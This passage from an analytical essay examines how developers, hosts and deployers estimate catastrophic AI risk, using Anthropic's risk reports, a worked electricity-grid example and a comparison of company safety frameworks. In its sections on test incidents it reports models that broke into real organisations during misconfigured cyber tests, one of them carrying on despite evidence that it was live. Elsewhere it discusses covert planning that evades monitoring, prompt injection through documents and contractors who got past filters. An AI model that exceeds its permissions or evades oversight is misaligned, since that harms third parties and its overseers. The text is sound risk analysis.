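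Quicker tests give only a lower bound on a model's ability once the model solves nearly everything in them. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August report on an unreleased model, which the company calls Model 2. Anthropic is less confident in its assessment than it was in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests no longer register improvements.

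### How Anthropic builds an estimate

Anthropic has tried to combine such evidence into overall ratings of risk. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, was the first under the latest version of its safety policy. The report covers all of Anthropic's models, including those used only internally, and takes account of safeguards as well as abilities.

| Type of risk | Rating in February 2026 |
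|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model with high-stakes access | Very low but not negligible |
| Very fast automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Anthropic considers both the marginal risk that its systems add to those of other AI developers and what it calls the absolute risk, which is the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. An estimate of absolute risk is closer to what an electricity company needs, but it covers the AI industry as a whole rather than a particular site. Anthropic's analysis can also fall short on subjects it is well placed to assess, such as its own automated R&D. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment, found that the section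 did not adequately support its conclusion.

The reasoning became more explicit over the year. In April, the Alignment Risk Update split the risk from misalignment into the chance that a model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. In August, Anthropic's second Risk Report used three factors, which thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary, sets out:

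*risk = probability of occurrence × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated*

Anthropic applies the formula separately to misalignment it already knows about and to two kinds it might have missed, then adds the three products. The two kinds are pervasive misalignment, which would affect a model's behaviour in many situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in particular ones.

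| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm | Share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since Anthropic has observed it | Low | Low |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low | Not rated separately | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low, with less confidence | Low |

This layout makes the weak points easier to find. thezvi disputes that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent harm from a model that was misaligned in most situations without anyone noticing, because the company's monitoring would already have failed. The factors aren't independent, as with the safeguards and site defences in the worked example, so the third column has to describe defences against a model that has already evaded detection.

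Many of the ratings also rest on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, such as planning a harmful action without leaving traces in their written reasoning. Suppose this claim has a 5 per cent chance of being false, and the risk is 1 unit if it is true and 100 units if it is false. The expected risk is then 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 5.95 units. Five of those units come from the possibility that the claim is false, so further evidence about covert abilities would improve the estimate more than refining the other factors.

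Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish related evidence in a different form, with each document covering a particular model or release. Google DeepMind's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro compares test results with the "critical capability levels" in the company's framework and concludes that the model had reached none of them. OpenAI's system cards, which accompany its major releases, similarly compare models with its capability thresholds and describe the safeguards. Separate reports suit a customer deciding which model to buy, but they make it harder to see the combined risk from a developer's activities.

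### Harm inside other organisations

Most of the evidence behind Anthropic's misalignment ratings comes from inside the company. In February, Anthropic expected major governments and technology companies, including rival AI developers, to make substantial use of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, but acknowledged that it knew less about exactly how they would use it. The eight pathways to harm it assessed still included sabotage of research at other AI developers and of decisions in major governments.

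The April update left out those two pathways, which was reasonable, since only a small set of outside customers had access to Mythos Preview. Anthropic included them again in August. It argued that external use posed less risk than internal use because it was probably smaller in volume and more cautious.

Anthropic can partly check the claim about volume against its own traffic. The claim about caution concerns what other organisations let the model do and how closely they supervise it, and those organisations know this better than Anthropic does. For example, Anthropic may not know whether a government department still reviews every line of code the model writes.

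Lower volume also has a drawback. Part of Anthropic's case for its internal safety is that a misaligned model would probably need many attempts to cause a catastrophe, and monitoring would catch at least one of them. With fewer attempts there are fewer chances to catch one. Suppose a model inside Anthropic would make up to 50 harmful attempts. Monitoring catches each attempt with a probability of 10 per cent, after which staff stop the model, and each attempt that escapes detection has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding. The chance of a successful attempt is about 8.2 per cent. Now suppose another organisation uses the model a tenth as much, so that it makes only five attempts, but has no effective monitoring. The chance there is 1 − 0.99^5, or about 4.9 per cent. A tenfold fall in volume has not even halved the risk. (The numbers are invented, but any organisation that monitors less than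 Anthropic does would show the same effect to some degree.)

These pathways include neither the electricity company nor a blackout caused by an innocent error. In February, Anthropic's description of the threat included innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations. The Alignment Risk Update in April excluded "honest mistakes" and intentional misuse, and thezvi notes that the August report also excludes honest mistakes. A narrower scope is easier to assess, and Anthropic has other work on misuse. But a utility that read "very low" as the chance of a dangerous switching order would be relying on an assessment that did not cover such orders.

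### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's rating for catastrophic harm from misalignment stayed at "very low" through the spring, though in April the company said the risk was higher than for earlier models. The system card for its June models briefly gave the rating as "low" by mistake, and Anthropic (2026) corrected it to "very low" on 25 June. Seven weeks later, the company raised the rating to "low".

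The reason was a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's account of its own incidents, Claude models with access to the open internet broke into real organisations' systems while attempting a test exercise, because they wrongly believed that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. In some cases an older model continued after seeing evidence that it was on the open internet, while the latest model stopped once it recognised this. The behaviour is hard to place in the report's categories, because the false belief looks like an honest mistake, but continuing despite the evidence looks worse than a mistake.

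As thezvi points out, Anthropic discovered the break-ins only through a large retrospective review, which it carried out after similar events at OpenAI. This is the more troubling fact for an estimate, because several of the company's reassuring conclusions depend on the assumption that it would notice if its models behaved badly.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported a "very low" rating, and that senior staff disagreed over whether to change it. In September, the System Card kept the new rating and again attributed it to greater uncertainty.

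Uncertainty can justify raising an estimate even if the most likely value has not changed. If a risk follows a lognormal distribution, its average is the median multiplied by e^(σ²/2), where σ measures the spread on a logarithmic scale. Increasing σ from 1 to 2 makes the average about 4.5 times as high without changing the median. This happens because greater uncertainty makes very bad outcomes more likely, and those outcomes account for most of the expected harm.

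thezvi agrees with the change and adds that the report's own reasoning required it. Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, such as someone planting a hidden instruction during training, as "low". A total that includes a low risk cannot be very low.

A customer can't work out from any of this how much the risk rose. The electricity company can multiply a 5 per cent failure rate by the failure rate of its own defences, but it can't do this calculation if the rate is only described as "low".

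### Eleven months without filters

The August report also revised a rating after the fact. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers, separate models that screen conversations to block help with biological weapons. The Next Web reports that until April 2026 these classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors produce training data by conversing with Anthropic's models and judging their answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

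A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, so there were no logs to review as usual. Outside vendors, rather than Anthropic, vetted the contractors. Many vendors could not have screened out even the less expert attackers Anthropic worries about, and the company thinks such an attacker could probably have got a job testing its models for dangerous behaviour.

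After finding the gap, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen safety tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations had both legitimate and potentially harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk. That is reassuring, but staff read only flagged conversations, so they would not have found harmful ones that Sonnet 5 missed.

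Anthropic now rates the risk that its models posed in February as "low" instead of "very low", because the earlier report had not considered these platforms. It also believes other, similar problems are more likely to exist than it had thought. A few contractors used another flaw in the platforms to obtain an access key and ran models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without its biological filters for about two weeks. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes.

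The developer's access did not prevent these failures. The developer could measure how well its classifiers worked where they ran, but it had not checked that they ran everywhere. Other companies held the evidence about who was using the platforms, even though the platforms were part of the developer's operations.

A gap in the safeguards can also greatly increase an estimate, even if little ordinary traffic passes through it, because the effect depends on the share of attackers who find it. In the worked example, 5 per cent of attempts get past the safeguards. Suppose a fifth of the attackers find a route where no safeguards operate. The overall proportion that gets through is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 1, or 24 per cent, and the expected loss rises from $10 million to $48 million a year.

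### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, people can run the model on their own computers, train it further and remove its safeguards. The developer has no record of what they do and cannot withdraw the copies.

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers could not observe how people would misuse them, so they tried to estimate the worst case by acting as a capable attacker. They trained the larger model to perform as well as possible on hazardous biology and cybersecurity tasks. The resulting model performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold in both fields. It did slightly better than existing open-weight models on some biology tasks, but not by enough to substantially advance what such models could do. These findings contributed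 to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

This approach tests one modified version of the model that ought to be more dangerous than nearly all of the thousands users might make, so the developer doesn't have to predict each one. It works only if OpenAI's researchers tried at least as hard as real attackers will and had methods at least as good. That was plausible in August 2025, given the company's expertise and computing power. It becomes less certain as training methods improve, because attackers can apply new methods to old weights. A developer can repeat the test later, but a worse result would come too late to change the decision to release.

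The study also left out how many people would try to misuse the model and how well their targets would defend themselves. Its comparison with other open-weight models concerned marginal risk, which can be far below the total. Suppose the attackers in the worked example switch to an open-weight model that gives them the same help with no safeguards. The electricity company then has to replace the 5 per cent in its calculation with 100 per cent:

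*20 × 1 × 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.1 events a year*

The expected loss is $200 million a year, 20 times the original figure. The marginal risk of releasing the model could still be close to zero if an equally capable one was already available.

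## What deployers can estimate

Once attackers have an open-weight model without safeguards, the frontier developer can do little to reduce the expected loss of $200 million a year, but the electricity company still can. If it halved the chance that its defences fail, which the worked example put at 0.25, the expected loss would fall by $100 million a year. Testing a model can't reveal that chance, because it depends on the relays, passwords and people at one site.

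*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts two approaches to safety. In the downstream approach, which is traditional in safety engineering, engineers assess a system for the setting where it will be used. For example, they assess a self-driving car for particular roads, speed limits and weather. In the upstream approach, which researchers usually take with frontier models, they ask what a model could do in any setting, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. The electricity company could apply the downstream approach to its switching agent, largely with methods it already has.

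### What the electricity company can measure

The company would begin by finding out what the agent can reach. The vendor's manual lists the agent's tools, but the agent's account may be able to do more, because old permissions may not have been removed and systems may share passwords. An engineer should therefore log in with the agent's own credentials, on a copy of the control system, and try every command. This gives a count of the circuit breakers the agent can open, with and without someone's approval. The engineer should also look for indirect routes, such as a schedule file that the agent can edit and that another program carries out automatically.

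The company then needs to know what would happen if those breakers opened. Electricity companies already simulate the loss of a line or a transformer to check that the rest of the network can carry the load, and they can run the same software on orders the agent might send. The number of combinations makes this difficult. With 500 breakers there are 124,750 possible pairs and about 20.7 million groups of three. If the company limits the agent to 40 breakers in one district, there are only 9,880 groups of three. Tight permissions therefore lower the risk and mean that estimating it takes much less simulation.

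Login records show which employees give the agent instructions. But the agent also reads fault reports, emails and contractors' notes, and an attacker could hide instructions in any of them. The company can list the sources outsiders can write to, put harmless instructions in test documents, and count how often the agent follows them.

The engineer's catch rate, which was 95 per cent in the worked example, needs checking more than once. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026), a paper by legal researchers at Queen Mary University of London, warns that people who approve an AI's suggestions may come to rubber-stamp them. To check for this, the company could mix dangerous test orders in with the real ones and block the test orders from taking effect. If the engineer catches 190 out of 200 test orders, the true catch rate probably lies between 91 and 97 per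 cent. The engineer therefore probably misses between 3 and 9 per cent of dangerous orders, and this threefold range carries over into the estimate of blackouts.

If the vendor's setting lets orders through without approval, what matters most is how quickly someone can stop the agent, which the company can measure in drills. An agent that sends an order every two seconds will have sent 45 by the time a controller cuts it off after 90 seconds. The slowest drills matter more than the average one, because a night shift that takes ten minutes to stop the agent lets through 300 orders.

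Energy economists estimate the cost of an outage using the value of lost load, the damage per unit of electricity that customers wanted and did not get. Suppose a region that normally draws 4,000 megawatts has no power for 25 hours. It goes without 100,000 megawatt-hours, and at $20,000 each the damage is $2 billion. The company can estimate the megawatts from its meters and the hours from its plans for restarting the network. However, a single price is poorly suited to estimating the damage from a catastrophe, because the harm per hour rises once hospitals' generators run out of fuel.

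None of these measurements requires access to the model's weights or training records. (Most would be worth making even if a new employee drafted the orders.)

### The argument from context

The best-known general case for looking beyond the model is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 Normal Tech essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying the setting in which people use it.

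Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends emails that trick people into opening a malicious web page or attachment. The email may contain nothing worse than a request to click on a link, because the malicious part is the page, which the model never sees when it writes the email. To prevent this, a developer would have to make the model refuse to write emails, including the many that are harmless. *AI as Normal Technology*, a longer essay they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, extends the point to a whole attack. Finding targets, reading their public profiles and drafting messages are all innocent tasks, and they become a crime only when the attacker's own program combines them.

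They conclude that the main defences belong where an attack arrives. For phishing, that means email filters and web browsers. For biological weapons, it means the companies that sell materials and can screen orders.

This is a strong argument against relying on a developer's safeguards alone, but a weaker one for giving the estimate to deployers. In the phishing example, the deployer is the attacker, who knows the context but won't publish a risk estimate. Email providers and the attacker's targets know how well the defences work, but they may not use AI at all. The electricity company is unusual because it is both the deployer and the target when an attacker works through the company's own switching agent. It can therefore see more of the attack than most deployers could.

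The Normal Tech essay is mainly about misuse, and Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument applies less strongly to other failures. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures work best in the model and others in the surrounding system, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. The worked example supports the reply, because stronger safeguards and stronger site defences reduce the expected loss in the same proportion.

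Legal scholars applied similar reasoning to European law in February 2023, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. They proposed that duties such as risk management should apply to specific high-risk applications rather than to the pre-trained model, though they allowed that rules against discrimination might apply to the model's developer. This division spares developers from assessing every possible use of a general-purpose model. It also moves work and legal exposure from developers to their customers, so developers have a commercial reason to favour it.

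Reed and colleagues reach a less one-sided conclusion. They say that neither the developer nor the deployer sees the whole system, and that the deployer may never hear about weaknesses others found earlier in the supply chain. A supplier may keep weaknesses confidential or not know about them. Some may not exist until someone combines several suppliers' technologies.

Estimating each factor of a risk separately can miss that last possibility. Suppose the vendor's agent resends any order that gets no reply within five seconds, and the electricity company's control system replies slowly when it is busy. Each arrangement is sensible by itself, but on a stormy night the control system would fill up with repeated orders, some of them out of date. The vendor could thoroughly test its agent, and the company its control system, without either finding the problem. Only a test of the two together under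 heavy load would reveal it, and only the electricity company has both.

Reed and colleagues would leave the main responsibility with the electricity company but extend duties to its suppliers, according to how much each contributes to a risk, knows about it, controls it and could do to prevent it. Different companies may rank highest on different criteria. In the storm example, the vendor wrote the rule about resending orders, but the electricity company can switch the agent off. Microsoft funded the research. It develops AI and supplies it to other companies, so it has an interest in how regulators divide the duties, although bringing suppliers into regulation would not obviously benefit it.

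### Tests that reached the open internet

Several accidents in 2026 provided evidence of how much a setting can matter. They happened in cybersecurity tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for several frontier developers, and included the break-ins that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment rating.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. Anthropic told its models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines in Irregular's test environment were connected to the internet without either company knowing. The break-ins affected three organisations, and the earliest happened in April.

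Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests the same day and had identified the three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

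In a far larger review, Anthropic counted four incidents and found no others as severe. The review covered 481 million transcripts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Irregular had built the tests in all four cases, though Anthropic's later account refers to it only as the same evaluation partner.

Other developers had similar accidents. According to Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026), Meta said on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake by its testing partner gave the model internet access. The partner, Irregular, told NPR (2026) that the incident was of the same nature as Anthropic's. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a report that Google has confirmed its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, also during a test run by Irregular.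 In a letter about Meta's case, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called such misconfigurations unacceptable and warned that a future model could compromise critical infrastructure.

These accidents support the argument from context. Anthropic had run its models without their usual cyber safeguards to measure what they could do, which it considers safe only when the test environment is properly contained. No test of the models alone would have revealed that the environment was open. The accidents also fit what Reed and colleagues describe, since the danger came from giving models internet access while telling them they had none. The statement would have been harmless if it were true, and the access would have been less dangerous if the models had known about it.

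But the settings belonged to the developers and their contractor, not to customers. Anthropic and Irregular controlled the setting and were still wrong about it for about three months, although testing dangerous models is part of their business. An electricity company could easily be wrong about its own network for longer, which is a good reason to test the agent's permissions one by one instead of trusting the manual. The break-ins also came to light through the developer's records of what its models did, not through anything at the affected sites.

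Behavior also varied by model. The older model carried on, the latest one stopped, and a third, Claude Mythos 5, suspected that it was on the real internet but reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison, so the differences might not hold up in one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which the testers knew the model had internet access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, deliberately gave Mythos 5 this access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. An electricity company with an accurate list of its agent's permissions would likewise know what the agent could do, but would still need evidence about what it was likely to do.

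### Too few events and too little expertise

A single deployer will rarely see enough failures to get that evidence from experience. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six of them involved a break-in, or about one in 23,500. Four of the six came from the same exercise. A company that ran a few thousand tasks under similar conditions would probably see no break-ins, though it might see several if it happened to set up that exercise.

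The problem is worse for blackouts. If they occur at a constant average rate of *r* a year, the chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record:

*r = ln 20 / T ≈ 3 / T*

After one year without a blackout, the electricity company can rule out only rates above about three a year. It would need 600 years without a blackout to show from experience alone that the rate is below one in 200 years. A thousand companies could pool that much experience in a little over seven months, but only if their sites were alike, and the whole reason for asking deployers is that their sites differ.

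The company can do better by measuring the more frequent steps that lead to a blackout, though even these can be rare. At the earlier rate of one dangerous draft in 10,000, the company should expect one a year. Finding exactly one in the first year would be consistent with a true average anywhere from one in 40 years to more than five a year. If the company ran the agent on 100,000 situations from its archives, it would expect about ten dangerous drafts, enough to estimate the rate to within a fourfold range. Checking all 100,000 drafts at one minute each would take one person roughly a working year.

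By then the agent may have changed. Reed and colleagues describe how an agent's behaviour can drift as it accumulates interactions, and the vendor may also have replaced the underlying model. The measurements of breakers and relays would still be valid, but the company would have to repeat those that involve the agent's behaviour.

The company also has to run all these tests with the developer's safeguards on. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour in the misconfigured tests, so a customer who tested one of those models as sold would have seen nothing alarming.

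Many deployers also lack people who could do this work. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in making society resilient to attacks rather than restrict which models companies can release. They list power grids, hospitals and schools among today's poorly defended systems, and propose AI-assisted testing for organisations that cannot currently defend themselves. If they are right that risk is best reduced through the defences at each site, many of the organisations with the most useful evidence are poorly equipped to collect it.

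Deployers also lack an established method for assessing risk. Ziosi and colleagues describe the available frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose abilities depend on the prompts, tools and other systems around them. The EU's AI Act requires some deployers to assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights, but Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, found little agreement on how to do so. Catastrophic risk is a different subject, and deployers have the added difficulty of estimating something they have never seen.

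Finally, a deployer may count only the harm it would suffer or be blamed for. The electricity company has more reason to consider blackouts than to ask whether an agent with an unnoticed internet connection could damage an unrelated business, as happened in the misconfigured tests. A complete estimate would have to cover everything the agent can reach, inside and outside the company.

### Where the setting matters most

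How much these limits matter depends on the hazard. For an agent in a critical system, differences between sites can easily outweigh differences between models. Take the blackout caused by an honest mistake, with one dangerous draft a year, and vary only the arrangements at the site:

| Arrangement | Chance a dangerous order gets past approval | Chance the relays fail to contain it | Blackouts a year |
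|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer approves every order | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| No approval step | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Engineer approves, and the agent can reach only well-protected parts of the network | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00005 |

The highest figure is 2,000 times the lowest, although every arrangement uses the same model. A model that made a tenth as many dangerous drafts would cut each figure by a factor of ten, which is valuable but much less than the difference between the arrangements.

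Context helps a deployer much less when a determined customer wants to misuse a general-purpose model. Suppose a vendor sells an AI assistant for biologists, and one of its 100,000 customers wants to make a weapon. The vendor knows that person's email address, payment details and questions, but as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, most of the questions would be about synthetic biology in general. A check that caught 90 per cent of malicious customers and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of honest ones would still flag about 1,000 honest customers, so the chance that any one flagged customer was the malicious one would be less than one in 1,000.

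The vendor's knowledge would be more useful if the vendor sold only to laboratories that vet their own staff. That would reduce the number of malicious customers, and the vendor could measure how strict the vetting was. With open sign-up, it matters more how strong the model's safeguards are and how much help it can give, and the vendor has to rely on the developer for estimates of both.

Misalignment falls in between. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an organisation will not let an AI system make important decisions until it has proved reliable in less important work. A deployer would see that record at first hand. The electricity company might let the agent schedule maintenance for a year before allowing it to draft switching orders. This sensible precaution would expose an agent that was careless or took instructions too literally, but not one that behaved well until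 it gained access to something important. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models, though they expect developers to be able to deal with it as an engineering problem. The company could still use its list of breakers to work out a limit on what a deceptive model could do to the grid.

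## How company safety frameworks divide the work

The biology vendor and the electricity company both need a frontier developer to tell them how often people get past the safeguards and how much help the model then gives them. Whether anyone works out these numbers depends largely on the developer's frontier safety framework, its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies had followed by early 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an essay by Williams and Freund for the AI policy research organisation GovAI.

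METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the elements that companies' safety policies share, including testing a model at its full ability, setting conditions for halting development and deciding how often to test. These are all jobs for the developer.

### Nine frameworks compared

In each of the nine frameworks below, the company estimates the risk from its own models. The rows for Anthropic and OpenAI describe the policies in use in autumn 2026. The other rows describe texts from 2025 and leave out any later revisions.

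| Framework | Who makes the estimate | Probability and severity | Assumed downstream use | What deployers are told or asked to do | What triggers a new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Staff draft it; the chief executive and a designated officer approve it | In words, often combined | Most users behind filters, trusted users exempt from some | Keep a human in charge of high-risk uses, under a separate usage policy | Three to six months passing, or a significantly riskier model |
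| OpenAI, April 2025 and May 2026 | Staff advise; leadership decides | Severity defined; tiers describe capabilities | Most users behind safeguards, selected ones with fuller cyber access | Follow usage rules | A new model, a riskier integration, or a six-monthly check |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The company | No figures | Misuse by users, or theft of the model | No specific task | A new frontier model, or a version with meaningful new abilities |
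| Meta, February 2025 | The company | Outcomes described, no probabilities | Closed or open release | Read model cards and guides | Changes in models or threats |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff assess; executives decide | Four risk levels, no figures | Safeguards and institutions outside the model count | Read guidance on abilities, limits and banned uses | Release, or a six-monthly check |
| Amazon, February 2025 | Staff assess; senior leaders review | Capability thresholds, no figures | Access with safeguards | Read model documentation | A new model or major update |
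| xAI, August 2025 | The company | Limits on test scores, no probability of harm | Public use behind filters, with fuller access possible for trusted parties | No specific task | New models and retesting |
| NVIDIA, February 2025 | The company | A scoring method, no published results | Depends on ability, use and autonomy | Read model cards | A new model or use |
| Cohere, February 2025 | The company | In words | Business customers, often on their own systems | Follow guidance and run their own controls | A new model |

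No framework gives the probability of a harmful event as a number. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found no published probability or severity scores for the risk scenarios.

The assumptions about downstream use are also broad. Most concern whether customers can download the model and whether they are members of the public or trusted partners. NVIDIA's framework comes closest to a safety engineer's approach because its score depends on a model's use and autonomy. An agent that sends switching orders unsupervised would score higher than the same model answering questions about circuit breakers. But NVIDIA would have to know about the agent to score it.

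OpenAI faces the same difficulty. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for legal compliance, requires it to revise a model's risk report if new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. If the vendor's agent starts to send switching orders without the engineer's approval, the integration becomes riskier, but OpenAI can respond only if it finds out about the change.

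Developers can also turn an assumption about how their models will be used into a rule. Hindustan Times' *AI has feelings?* describes changes to Anthropic's usage policy that take effect in November 2026. In high-risk fields such as health, law and finance, a person must be able to review and change the model's recommendations. When an agent controls hardware, a qualified person must watch its autonomous actions and be able to stop them.

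A rule like this reduces risk only where deployers obey it. In the earlier example of an honest mistake, a site where an engineer approved every order had 0.005 blackouts a year and a site with no approval step had 0.1. Suppose a usage rule required approval and one site in 20 ignored it:

*0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00975 blackouts a year per site*

The average risk is almost double what the developer would calculate by assuming that every deployer complied. To correct the figure, the developer would need to know how many deployers break the rule.

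### What Anthropic estimates and what it promises

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of Anthropic's publicly available models, along with any internal model that poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those in earlier reports. Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds.

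Anthropic's own experts draft the report. For each threat, they describe how the harm could happen, what the models can do and which safeguards are in place. They then analyse the absolute risk that remains, rate the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help govern the company.

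The August 2026 report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the misalignment assessment. Anthropic recognises the danger in relying on such help. Once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, it wants developers to consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

The policy does not require Anthropic to collect evidence from deployers. A Risk Report must include any other considerations that matter to the analysis, which can include facts about customers' sites, but nobody has the job of gathering them. The Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. That review could cover a contract with a large cloud company, but probably not one with a utility that buys an agent from a vendor.

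Alongside the reports, Anthropic sets out four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. For these, it lists what it plans to do itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

For known weapons, Anthropic's own commitments are close to what it recommends for all developers. It promises to keep safeguards at least as strong as its current ones, including filters on the model's conversations, restrictions on who can bypass them and payments to people who find weaknesses. It recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet that standard itself but does not guarantee it.

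The gap is wider for automated research. Anthropic would consider the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation had plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. (If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the pace would fit two years' progress into one, equivalent to an 81-fold increase.) At that point, developers should be able to argue that even users backed by the strongest states could not use or steal a model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require RAND Security Level 4, a standard meant to stop states from stealing model weights. In its own plan, Anthropic promises ambitious security research, comprehensive records of its AI development and better testing, but it does not commit to Level 4.

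A customer estimating how well a model is protected should therefore use Anthropic's own plan, and reports on how well it works, rather than the industry recommendations. The plan includes public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic can revise. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as effectively as all the participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged this by comparing an automated attack system with the reward programmes it had run between April and September for attacks on its biological weapons filters.

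The Financial Times reported in November that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish news summary. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, criticised Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself.

Anthropic argues that in the long term, third parties should decide which developers must provide risk analyses and whether their arguments are good enough, because developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment.

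### When the host has its own framework

Microsoft develops models and sells access to other companies' models through its cloud. Its February 2025 *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares a title with a later OpenAI document, covers the risks of Microsoft's own most capable models.

Microsoft first tests models for general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering, that tend to precede dangerous ones. It runs this test during training and before release, then repeats it at least every six months because new tools and further training can make an existing model more capable. If the screening suggests that a model is at the frontier, experts examine its ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously, and place it at one of four levels from low to critical.

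Microsoft next considers factors outside the model, including safeguards in the surrounding system and institutions that could prevent the harm. It also considers how much the model adds to tools that people can already get, including open-weight models. Executives then decide whether to deploy the model, and models at the two higher levels need further safeguards and review.

This process allows for the possibility that a model is less dangerous in one setting than another. But an assessment of a general-purpose model has to describe the setting in general terms. For example, Microsoft could take into account that electricity companies usually have protective relays without knowing whether the relays at a particular substation work.

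Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 7 per cent for identifying risks, tied with Cohere and Naver for the lowest score among the twelve companies. Microsoft scored 28 per cent for treating risks, behind only Anthropic and OpenAI. These scores fit its framework, which gives more detail on assessing a model and responding to the result than on how a catastrophe might unfold.

Suppose the vendor rents an Anthropic model through Microsoft's cloud and builds the switching agent on it. Anthropic estimates the model's risk, while Microsoft has evidence about the vendor's account and the service that runs the model. Neither company would usually see that the agent has access to circuit breakers. Anthropic's estimate also depends on its safeguards working on Microsoft's service, so one of the companies has to check that they do. A developer can fail to notice missing safeguards even in its own operations,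 as happened with the contractor platforms that ran for eleven months without biological filters.

Amazon and Google make their own models and also host other companies' models. Hosts could contribute much more to a risk estimate than they do under these frameworks. For instance, a host can see when one customer uses several developers' models, while each developer sees only the use of its own.

### Access tiers and vetted customers

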